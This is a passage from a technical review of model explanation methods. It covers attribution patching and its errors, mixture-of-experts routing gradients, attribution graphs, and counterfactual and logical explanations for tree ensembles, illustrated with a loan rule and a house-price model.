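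A more direct test is to change the experts at one token and run the rest of the model. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, did this in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, on correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. For each token, they compared the router's chosen set of experts with 32 sampled sets of the same size, and recorded the probability of the actual next token under each. They grouped tokens by the average of this probability across the sampled sets.

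| Average probability under the alternatives | Share of tokens | Router's choice | Best choice tested | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.2 |
| 50 to 90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 11.0 |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 20.4 |

The choice of experts hardly matters for most tokens but matters a great deal for a small minority. The last column overstates the effect of a typical switch because it shows the best of 33 routes, chosen in hindsight, and because many of the alternatives replace several experts at once. Three other models showed the same pattern, with differences of 12 to 25 points in the lowest group.

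Yoon and colleagues also derive the gradient of the loss C with respect to an expert's score:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_j}=\mathbf{1}\{j\in S\}\,w_j\,\nabla_f C\cdot\big(E_j(x)-f(x)\big)$$

The indicator makes the gradient exactly zero for every unchosen expert, just as the gradient for the loan applicant's income was zero. Yet the table shows that choosing other experts can matter a lot. A small gradient in a stable region still gives some information about the slope, but the gradient for an unchosen expert would be zero whether that expert was useless or much better than the chosen ones.

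Engineers can restore smoothness in two ways. Tran Huu and colleagues let experts just below the cutoff contribute with a weight that fades to zero, which removes the jump. In a small language model, this used half an extra expert per token on average and slightly improved prediction. However, experts further below the cutoff still get a zero gradient, and a narrow fade can be very steep. Engineers can also record the chosen experts and hold them fixed. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) does this to restore a first-order approximation that routing had undermined, though in a training objective rather than an attribution.

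Fixing the routes should help gradient attributions in the same way, but the explanation then leaves out how the input affects the choice of experts. Measuring that effect requires running other routes, as Yoon and colleagues did. A layer that picks 8 of 128 experts has about 1.4 trillion possible routes.

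## Attribution patching checked against real interventions

Nobody can try every route through a mixture-of-experts layer, and even an ordinary network has more components than an analyst can test one at a time. Activation patching tests a single component. The analyst runs a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name, and then repeats the first run with one activation a changed to its value from the second run, a + δ. If M is a scalar output, such as the logit of one name minus the logit of another, the component's effect is

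$$\Delta = M(a+\delta)-M(a)$$

Attribution patching estimates this difference from the gradient:

$$\hat\Delta=\nabla_a M(a)\cdot\delta$$

Attribution patching applies the first-order estimate used for word swaps to activations inside the network. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Activation patching needs a separate run for each one, while attribution patching estimates all of their effects with two forward passes and one backward pass.

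The pair also lets analysts test a local explanation directly. Once an analyst has chosen the two prompts and the output M, one more run of the model gives Δ exactly, whereas people can argue about the right Shapley score for a loan applicant. Analysts therefore often compute all the estimates and then measure the components with the largest ones. This catches components that the gradient overrates but misses those it underrates, because analysts don't go on to measure them.

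### Early comparisons

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared attribution patching estimates with measured effects for the connections between components of a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained 27 percent of the variance in the measured effects (R² = 0.27), and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. They conclude that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

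The slope is weak evidence of overestimation. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and the slope of an ordinary least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. That ratio is therefore about 1.02, so the estimates were roughly the right size overall but often assigned to the wrong connections. Attribution patching did overestimate a few outliers. When Syed and colleagues moved one of these activations gradually from its old value to its new one, the output rose quickly at first and then leveled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the effect.

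Researchers had earlier identified the circuits, or subnetworks, responsible for three tasks. On two of them, ranking connections by their estimated effects recovered these circuits better than an automated search using real interventions, despite the weak correlation, so crude estimates can evidently be good enough for ranking.

The choice of metric M can also make the estimate useless. Some researchers use the KL divergence between the original and patched output distributions. This is zero before any patch and can't be negative, so the starting point is a minimum and every component's gradient is zero. This can happen even when the model is smooth, and using a different M solves the problem.

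### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues traced many underrated components to the softmax inside attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. Each comparison gives a score, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Suppose that there are two earlier tokens, the second has a score of 0, and the first has a score of s. The weight on the first token is

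$$w=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+1}$$

Suppose s is 6 on the original prompt, which gives a weight of 0.998. Patching the first token's key lowers s to −2 and the weight to 0.119, a change of −0.878. The derivative at s = 6 is 0.0025, so the first-order estimate for a step of −8 is −0.020, about 45 times too small. An analyst who ranks keys by these estimates would probably not test this one with a real patch.

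Patching in the opposite direction hides the problem. At s = −2 the derivative is 0.105, and the estimate for a step of +8 is 0.84, within 5 percent of the true change. The flat stretch at 6 has the same effect as the stable regions around natural activations, but here we know which operation causes the flatness.

Kramár and colleagues correct the estimate by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. If the logit rises by 3 for each unit of attention weight and the weight falls by 0.878, the corrected estimate is 3 × (−0.878) = −2.63, which is exact as long as the rest of the network responds linearly. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, many of the components whose effects were underestimated were queries and keys whose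 patches greatly changed the attention weights, and recomputing the softmax accounted for most of the improvement.

Kramár and colleagues also found that attribution patching can underestimate components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimated total is 0.01, ten times too small. To expose such cases, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This adds one backward pass per layer.

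### The error as a Taylor remainder

These repairs address particular operations. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, look for a general account of the error. If M has continuous second derivatives, then

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta+\Phi(\delta),\qquad |\Phi(\delta)|\le\frac{L_3}{6}\,\|\delta\|^3$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at a, and $L_3$ limits how fast that matrix can change along the line from a to a + δ. The first term on the right measures curvature in the direction of the patch. An analyst can compute it with one additional backward pass, without ever building the whole matrix.

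Dividing its size by that of the original estimate gives a reliability score:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

A score near zero suggests that the estimate is sound, while a score near 1 means that the omitted term is as large as the estimate. The score in the softmax example is 4, so that estimate is probably unreliable.

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 40 percent of them, including 89 percent of those whose error exceeded half the true effect. Only 36 percent of the flagged components had an error that large. These figures imply that about 3 percent of the unflagged components did, so the score is more reliable when it leaves an estimate unflagged than when it flags one.

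### Where the error arises

Zhang and Wang's central claim is that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patch, and little from the patched component. For a neuron, let z be the value that enters its activation function f, and let g describe how the rest of the network turns f(z) into the output. By the chain rule,

$$M''(z)=g''(f(z))\,f'(z)^2+g'(f(z))\,f''(z)$$

The first term contains the downstream curvature, and the second contains the neuron's own curvature. Zhang and Wang found that the full curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as f″ and almost uncorrelated with it. Using $\tfrac12 f''(z)\delta^2$ as a correction produced errors above 750 percent.

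That correction omits the factor g′, however, so it fails partly because it is wrongly scaled. Other results in the same paper suggest instead that the neuron's own activation function causes most of the error. Patching a neuron just before this function has exactly the same effect on the model as patching it just after, because the first value determines the second, but the estimates of that effect differ. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4 percent for estimates taken before the function and 6.2 percent for those taken after it. Estimating after the function also works better than applying the second-order correction before it, which leaves an error of 15.6 percent. Kramár and colleagues' repair likewise computes the nearest nonlinear step exactly and approximates the rest.

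For attention heads, Zhang and Wang's claim is true by construction. They patch a head's output after its softmax, so any remaining curvature must be downstream.

### The second-order correction

The correction adds the curvature term to the original estimate. When the patch is long, one such step can fail, so Zhang and Wang also divide the path into K equal parts and take the gradient and curvature afresh at the start of each:

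$$\hat\Delta_K=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big(h\cdot\nabla M(a+kh)+\tfrac12\,h^{\mathsf T}H(a+kh)\,h\Big),\qquad h=\delta/K$$

The bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of K. For the softmax example, the estimates are as follows.

| Method | Change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| First-order estimate | −0.020 |
| Second-order, one step | −0.098 |
| Second-order, five steps | −0.920 |
| True change | −0.878 |

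One step recovers little because the curvature at s = 6 is also tiny, while five steps reach the part of the curve where the weight drops.

The correction assumes that the response has a second derivative that changes at a rate of at most $L_3$, instead of assuming that the response is linear. Common transformer operations mostly satisfy the new assumption. To check whether the resulting bound is realistic, Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ from three points on each path and compared the bound with the error that remained after correction. The bound held for 82 percent of head-and-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95 percent in Gemma-2-2B. If the assumption is true, the bound always holds with the correct $L_3$, so the failures probably occurred because the three points missed the fastest change in curvature. In GPT-2, the failures were concentrated in the first layer, where the estimated $L_3$ was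 far larger than in the middle of the network.

The second-order correction doesn't help at a real jump. A decision tree's second derivatives are zero wherever its first derivatives are, and so are a model's second derivatives with respect to the score of an expert that its router didn't choose.

### Results in five model families

Zhang and Wang tested models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. In the names task, a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the second prompt swaps a name. In the years task, it completes "The war lasted from the year 17XX to the year 17" with a later year. In the facts task, it gives a factual completion. In the years and facts tasks, the second prompt has a random token in one position.

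The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Integrated Gradients moves one head at a time along the path, in ten steps.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
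| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | Not run |

On the names task, five steps usually remove most of the error. The exception is Pythia-410M, where a single step more than doubles the error because the patch changes the activations too much for one expansion to approximate. On the facts task, no method reduces the error much.

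The errors that persist are hard to explain as curvature. For a smooth function, Integrated Gradients along one head's path must converge to that head's exact effect as the steps get smaller, so errors from the kind of curvature in the Taylor formula would disappear with more steps. On Pythia-410M's names task, going from 10 to 35 steps left the error at about 18 percent. On its facts task, two different path methods both have errors of about 64 percent, within one point of each other. A very abrupt change between the sampled points could produce these errors, and so could a mismatch between the intervention that the researchers measured and the one they integrated.

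Zhang and Wang also report that the one-step correction reduces errors on attention heads by 72 to 90 percent. That figure describes typical heads, whose errors were already small. In Pythia-410M, for example, the median error across all heads fell from 4.1 to 1.1 percent. The table shows the heads with the largest effects, which matter most to an analyst.

One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names has a true effect of 0.765, which makes it the seventh most important of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates its effect at 0.174 and ranks it 27th, low enough that an analyst could leave it out of the circuit. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404, which recovers only 39 percent of the missing effect but moves the head up to 12th, back into the top 20.

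### What a correction costs

One run of the model gives a component's exact effect, so a correction that needs several passes for each component takes more compute than measuring the effect directly. Corrections save compute only if one pass serves many components. Zhang and Wang attribute their method's speed on large models to this kind of sharing. They compute the product Hδ once for all components and then extract each component's share.

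The shared product Hδ includes interactions between activations. Suppose $M=a_1a_2$, with both activations at 0 and both patches equal to 1. Patching either activation alone leaves $M$ at 0, so both true effects are 0, and the gradient correctly gives 0. But Hδ is (1, 1), because the slope for each activation depends on the other, so the shared correction adds one half to both estimates. The paper's formula avoids this error by using only a component's own curvature, which requires a separate calculation for each component.

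*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses the fact that, on one prompt, many neurons in a layer tend to have errors of the same sign. The method measures a small, representative sample of neurons with real patches, takes the median error, and adds it to every unmeasured estimate. It uses the rest of its budget, 256 measurements per layer, on the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with spending the same time measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates. Every correction comes from measured finite changes, so the method doesn't need a second derivative.

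The correction needs a sample that resembles the neurons it corrects. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the overall error rose in eight of nine settings. Reusing errors from earlier prompts of the same task was also unreliable. It cut the error in attention heads' estimated average effects by 75 to 79 percent on factual completions, but raised it by 52 percent for one model on the names task.

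### Two robot models

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested attribution patching on two models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instruction, for example by substituting a synonym, swapping "left" and "right", or deleting the whole instruction. They then patched each layer of the part of the model that generates movements. The output M was the difference between the predicted movement and a recorded demonstration.

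Estimated and measured effects had a correlation of 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for $\pi_{0.5}$, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The worst errors were in four layers of $\pi_{0.5}$, where the gradient-based estimates had the wrong sign. They were slightly positive, at most 0.0013, while the measured effects were negative and at least 38 times as large in magnitude.

Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097, although the rank correlation improved from 0.097 to 0.251. The failure is therefore not limited to one type of edit. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that a threshold or saturation may be responsible, which is plausible but untested. Shrinking the patch to a hundredth of its length would help test this. If the model is differentiable and the arithmetic is precise enough, the estimate should then nearly match the measured effect, and any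 remaining disagreement would suggest a calculation error.

The two models differ in how the instruction reaches the movement generator and in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause. It does show that a good match in one model is no reason to trust the gradient in another.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution patching gives each component a separate score. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) represents the connections between components as a graph. Its method first trains a substitute for the network's MLP blocks, made up of features, which are units that are rarely active and often have a recognizable meaning, such as "the word Sally" or "say a word that starts with D". Each feature outputs zero until its input h passes a threshold and then outputs h, so its output jumps at the threshold, as a decision tree's does.

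For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then make the calculation linear. They hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their current values, and add the substitute's remaining errors back in as constants. The edge from an active feature s to a feature t has the weight $a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activity of s and w is the strength of all the linear paths between them. The input to t is the sum of its incoming edges, including those from the prompt's tokens and the error constants:

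$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same construction and describes the result as locally linear around one input. The result reproduces the original model's output exactly on that input.

The match is guaranteed because the constants correct the substitute's errors, so, like completeness, it is no evidence that the edges are right. Without the constants and the fixed attention, the largest substitute for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues compare the linear version to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point of a function and less accurate farther away.

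They measured that drift by changing activations in both the linear version and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but they differed more over further layers, especially in size. The graphs were better at ranking influence. A feature's total influence on another, summed over all paths, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of actually switching the first feature off. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds such graphs for image generators, and its linear version is also exact. But when it used a graph to choose which features to alter in one model, the change still destroyed the pictured object in a third of cases.

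### Why a head looked where it did

Holding attention fixed removes the saturated softmax from the calculation, but the resulting graph can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly traces the answer to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't show how the model found that word. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases their graphs are essentially useless.

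Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. An attention score is a product of a query and a key. If the analyst writes the activations at both tokens as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,\big(u_i^{\mathsf T}\,W\,v_j\big)+\text{bias and error terms}$$

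Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activities of the features at the two tokens, $u_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, and $W$ is a matrix belonging to the head. In the example, part of the score came from a feature for names of aunts and uncles that was active on "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts.

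The decomposition explains the score before the softmax, but a large contribution to that score can still have little effect on the weight after the softmax. If one pair of features supplies 2 of the 6 points in the earlier two-token example, removing it lowers the weight only from 0.998 to 0.982. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain the competition between tokens. The method also loses some of the linearity of the original graphs, because it uses features of the residual stream and has to take gradients through the MLP blocks.

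### Features that stayed off

A graph can also omit the feature that matters most. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing why the "can't answer" features are off. By default the graph shows only active features, so it omits both these features and their suppression.

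Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1. The form of the question contributes 1.4 to its input, and two features that recognize the name contribute −0.5 each. The input is 0.4, so the feature is off. Its output has zero gradient with respect to every input, as the loan decision did for an applicant well inside the refusal region. Removing both recognition features would raise the input to 1.4 and switch the "can't answer" feature on. The graph is exact for the current pattern of active features, but it can't predict this change.

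Adding an inactive feature to the graph is easy once an analyst suspects it matters, but finding it among tens of millions is hard. For the example above, Ameisen and colleagues compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin" and looked at every feature active on either. This method requires a good guess about which second prompt to use.

They also suggest searching for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from switching on, by switching off each active feature in turn and recording which features switch on. This would miss the feature in the example, because removing one recognition feature raises its input only to 0.9. The search would have to remove pairs of features, and the roughly one hundred features active at a single token form about 4,950 pairs.

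## Counterfactual and logical explanations of a loan decision

One can apply the same kind of search to a whole model and look directly for a change in the input that would change the output. A counterfactual explanation is a smallest such change. Let $\hat x$ be an applicant's data, y the decision the applicant wants, and d a measure of distance. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, write the search essentially as

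$$\min_x\ d(x,\hat x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)=y,\quad x\in P\cap A$$

The set P contains plausible inputs, which resemble real data, and the set A contains inputs that this applicant could reach, so A can exclude inputs with a lower age. The definition uses only the model's outputs, so it applies whether those outputs jump or change gradually.

An abductive explanation lists feature values that are enough to guarantee the output. *Explainability is Not a Game* defines it as a set X of features such that

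$$\text{for all } x:\quad x_i=\hat x_i \text{ for every } i\in X \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=f(\hat x)$$

where removing any feature from X would break the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values, if they alone may change, can change the output. It resembles a counterfactual explanation without the new values.

The loan rule approves applicants with an income of at least 40 and a debt ratio below 0.3. Here are all three explanations for three applicants, at each of which the rule's gradient is zero.

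| Income, debt ratio | Decision | Change that reverses it | Abductive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 0.25 | Refused | Income up to 40 | Income | Income |
| 35, 0.45 | Refused | Income up to 40 and ratio below 0.3 | Income alone, or ratio alone | Both together |
| 60, 0.2 | Approved | Income below 40, or ratio up to 0.3 | Both together | Income alone, or ratio alone |

For the approved applicant, Integrated Gradients gave all the credit to one feature or the other, depending on the baseline. The abductive explanation correctly states that the approval rests on both, and it requires no baseline, noise scale or kernel width. (When a refused applicant's debt ratio must fall below 0.3, no ratio is the closest one, since 0.299 is closer than 0.29, and so on. Software therefore requires a small margin.)

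The last two columns determine each other. Every abductive explanation is a minimal set that shares a feature with each contrastive explanation, and vice versa. If an abductive set shared no feature with some contrastive set, one could change the output by changing only features in the contrastive set, which would contradict the guarantee that holding the abductive set fixed preserves the output.

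Minimal sets can differ in size. The small decision tree that Mardaoui and Garreau used to test LIME returns 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". For a review with all three words, "food" is one abductive explanation and the pair "about" and "everything" is another. The contrastive explanations are "food" with "about", and "food" with "everything". Both contrastive explanations contain two words, so no single deletion changes the output, which LIME's coefficients did not show.

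### Searching regions instead of points

A tree ensemble divides infinitely many possible inputs into finitely many regions, and its output is constant in each. The three-tree model of house prices has three thresholds for living area and two for quality, so it has twelve regions. The table gives the predicted log price in each region, relative to the prediction for a house with 1,000 square feet and quality 4.

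| | Under 1,500 sq ft | 1,500 to 1,599 | 1,600 to 1,799 | 1,800 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality under 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Quality 5 or 6 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Quality 7 or more | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Suppose the owner wants the smallest change that raises the log price by at least 0.25, or about 28 percent. Four regions qualify, and the nearest point in them must be either 1,800 square feet with quality 5 or 1,500 square feet with quality 7. If one point of quality counts as 100 square feet, the second is nearer, at a distance of 800 rather than 900. At 200 square feet per point, the first is nearer, at 1,000 rather than 1,100. At 150, they tie.

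Listing every region is infeasible for a large ensemble. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each have up to $32^{100}$, or about $10^{150}$, combinations of leaves, although many are impossible because their leaves have contradictory conditions. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine et al., 2026) instead encodes the regions as constraints for a solver.

1. Sort all the thresholds that the ensemble uses for a feature, and represent the feature by the interval it falls in. Two values in the same interval take the same branch at every split, so this step loses nothing.
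2. Give each leaf of each tree a variable that is 1 if the input reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise. Exactly one leaf per tree must have the value 1.
3. Require that if a leaf's variable is 1, every feature lies in an interval that the splits above that leaf allow.
4. Add up the values of the chosen leaves, and require the desired class to win by a small margin.
5. Minimize the total cost of moving each feature from its present value to the nearest edge of its new interval.

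The solver keeps the best answer so far and discards whole groups of regions that it can prove are no closer. When no regions remain, that answer is optimal. Parmentier and Vidal's OCEAN encodes the same problem as an integer program, with a left-or-right variable for each level of each tree and linear inequalities that keep the choices consistent. On random forests with 100 trees of depth five, Khouna, Emine and colleagues report median times of 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across ten datasets for their encoding, and 5.8 to 62 seconds for OCEAN.

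These trees are shallow. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, object that random forests normally use fully grown trees, which can have thousands of leaves. On such forests, OCEAN exceeded their 500-second limit for most datasets. Their own method searches only the regions that contain at least one actual data point, which takes about a second or less even with 1,000 trees. When OCEAN did finish, however, its counterfactuals were optimal, while theirs were about 2 to 11 times as far from the input.

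Another approach does most of the computation in advance. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, convert the forest into an equivalent list of boxes and store these in a search tree, so finding a counterfactual means finding the nearest box with the desired label. For one medical dataset, answering 1,000 queries took 32 seconds after 467 seconds of preparation, while OCEAN needed almost 12 hours. A version that stops after extracting a million boxes also proved every answer optimal in their tests, including on forests of 1,000 trees with depth ten. This weakens the objection about scale but doesn't remove it, because none of their five datasets resembles the handwritten digits on which Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada grew trees with over 9,000 leaves.

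### FOCUS and the return of the gradient

Lucic and Haned (2019), in *FOCUS*, smooth the trees instead. They replace each split with a logistic curve centered on its threshold. With income divided by 100, the loan rule becomes

$$\tilde f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sigma(x_1-0.4)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sigma(0.3-x_2)}}$$

where σ sets the steepness. Their method then moves the input by gradient descent to reduce

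$$\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=f(\hat x)\}\cdot \tilde p(x)+\beta\,d(x,\hat x)$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the smoothed model's probability for the original decision, and β sets how much staying close matters. The indicator makes the first term zero once the original trees' decision changes.

A larger σ approximates the real rule more closely but flattens the curve away from the threshold. For example, an applicant with an income of 20 is 0.2 below the threshold on this scale. With σ = 50, the income factor has a slope of only 0.0023 there, as on the steep logistic curve in the first section. With σ = 5, the slope is a useful 0.98, but the factor is 0.27 where the real rule gives 0. In the experiments, the smoothed models agreed with the originals on 70 to 95 percent of inputs.

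A poor approximation does less harm here than in an attribution, because the gradient only guides the search. The explanation itself is a finite change that the method checks on the original trees. With an inaccurate gradient, the method may return a larger change than necessary or find none, but it won't falsely claim that a change alters the decision.

Lucic and Haned compared FOCUS with DACE, which uses integer programming. The distances in the table account for correlations between features and cover only the inputs for which DACE found an answer.

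| Model | Mean distance, FOCUS | Mean distance, DACE | Found by FOCUS | Found by DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality, single tree | 0.542 | 1.325 | 1,470 of 1,470 | 241 |
| Loan default, single tree | 0.810 | 1.427 | 3,138 of 3,138 | 1,342 |
| Reoffending, single tree | 0.776 | 0.814 | 1,852 of 1,852 | 842 |
| Reoffending, boosted trees | 0.636 | 1.570 | 1,852 of 1,852 | 700 |
| Shopping, single tree | 0.023 | 0.050 | 3,699 of 3,699 | 362 |
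| Shopping, boosted trees | 0.303 | 3.230 | 3,699 of 3,699 | 448 |

DACE can return a more distant answer than a gradient method because its objective also penalizes unusual inputs, so this comparison doesn't show that gradients beat exact search. If a solver proves its answer optimal for the same distance and constraints, no gradient method can find a closer one. The free version of DACE's solver also couldn't handle the other six of the twelve models, which is a limit of that program and license more than of the approach.

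Another experiment in the same paper shows that FOCUS misses the optimum. Feature tweaking, an older heuristic, looks for leaves with a different prediction and changes the input just enough to reach one. On single trees, it found valid changes for every input. On three of the four single-tree datasets, FOCUS's average Euclidean distance was 11 to 19 percent larger than feature tweaking's, so it exceeds the optimum by at least that much. On ensembles, reaching a new leaf in one tree may not change the overall vote, and FOCUS usually did better.

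FOCUS also requires tuning. Lucic and Haned found valid answers for every input in all 42 settings, but they chose four parameters partly to achieve this. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada could not get answers for all ten test inputs per dataset, despite what they call their best efforts.

### What makes ensembles hard to explain

Exact methods avoid the uninformative gradient, but in the worst case they require enormous computation. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares the difficulty of explaining one tree with that of explaining many.

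| Task | One tree | Ensemble of trees |
|---|---|---|
| Check that given feature values guarantee the output | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Find the fewest features whose change can alter the output | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Find the fewest features that guarantee the output | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Compute SHAP scores for independent features | Polynomial time | #P-hard |

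Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For the other classes, no algorithm can guarantee this unless P = NP or a similar widely doubted equality holds. The third is the hardest of the three logical tasks because it requires searching over sets of features and checking each set against all inputs. For an ensemble, even finding a minimal set, which need not be the smallest, requires such checks.

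The tasks remain hard even when every tree has a fixed small size, because many small trees can together represent a complicated logical formula. Using fewer trees makes several of the tasks easier. For example, three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations of leaves, which a computer can check one by one. But linear classifiers have no leaves to list, and Bassan and colleagues prove that every task is hard for an ensemble of just two of them.

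These are worst-case results, and typical cases can be much easier. In experiments by Khouna, Emine and colleagues, their encoding and OCEAN each proved optimality within 15 minutes for more than 99 percent of queries on the default ensembles.

Regions can also help answer questions about a whole model. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the regions from which changing only certain features, such as sex or age, can shift the output by more than a chosen amount. They can also limit how many thresholds the change may cross. The loan rule has one threshold per feature, which gives four regions. Changing income alone can reverse the decision only in the two regions where the debt ratio is below 0.3, so the count for income is two.

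Their program, XCount, splits the count into overlapping parts and combines them into an estimate with a guaranteed error margin. On 3,194 test cases with 10 to 100 trees, it was about ten times as fast as the alternatives. As expected, the count fell when they regularized the ensembles (trained them to be simpler). But the count gives every region equal weight. A model could have thousands of sensitive regions in which no applicant ever falls, so a high count isn't an estimate of how many people a sensitive feature affects.

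### Whether the closest change is good advice

The house example shows two objections to counterfactual explanations. The best answer depends on how one compares different features, and several answers can tie. Lucic and Haned show the same for one person whom a loan model predicts will default. Minimizing the sum of the changes gives two large changes, one to a credit score and one to the share of available credit in use. Minimizing Euclidean distance gives several smaller changes. Two other distances give opposite changes to the person's number of accounts with a balance.

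They reply that counterfactuals should be a "menu of options", a phrase they take from Barocas and colleagues. Exact search can produce such a menu by excluding each answer it finds and running again. Offering a menu seems right, since the applicant knows better than the bank which change is easiest, but it gives up the idea that a decision has one explanation. Under the loan rule, each refused applicant still has a single closest counterfactual, because approval is a single box and the nearest point in it is the same for any weighting of the two features. But the approved applicant at (60, 0.2) has two ways to be refused, and which is closer depends on the weights.

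The closest change can also be implausible. Without a plausibility constraint, between 18 and 96 percent of the optimal counterfactuals found by Khouna, Emine and colleagues counted as plausible, depending on the dataset. Parmentier and Vidal address this with an isolation forest, a set of random trees in which an unusual input tends to reach a leaf after few splits. They encode these trees in the same optimization program and require the counterfactual's average path through them to be long enough. On credit-card default data, none of their unconstrained counterfactuals was plausible, and adding the constraint raised the average distance to the original input from 0.03 to 0.56. All the counterfactuals then counted as plausible, but the constraint guaranteed this because Parmentier and Vidal judged plausibility with the same isolation forest.

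Even plausible values may not correspond to anything the applicant can do. The applicant at (35, 0.45) must change both features, but the debt ratio depends on income, so a higher income changes both. This applicant pays 15.75 a year on debts, so raising income above 52.5 would bring the ratio below 0.3 with no change in payments. The applicant could also raise income to 40 and reduce payments to less than 12. The plain search treats the features as independent and finds only the second option. OCEAN accepts linear relations between features, but this one is a product and would need a different formulation. Khouna, Emine and colleagues leave changes that must follow a causal model to future work.

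Excluding unachievable changes also has a drawback. If the search can't change age, its results can't show that age affected the decision, and Lucic and Haned argue that applicants need this information to contest the decision. A bank could run the search twice, with the restriction to give advice and without it to disclose what the model uses.

### Advice that expires

An applicant may need months to raise their income, and the bank may retrain its model in the meantime. Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, retrained boosted trees on German credit data after removing a single data point. Only 72.8 percent of the counterfactuals from FOCUS and 72.9 percent of those from feature tweaking still worked, compared with 92.5 percent when the counterfactual was the nearest accepted example in the data. The closest counterfactuals are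 fragile because they are chosen to lie as near the decision boundary as possible.

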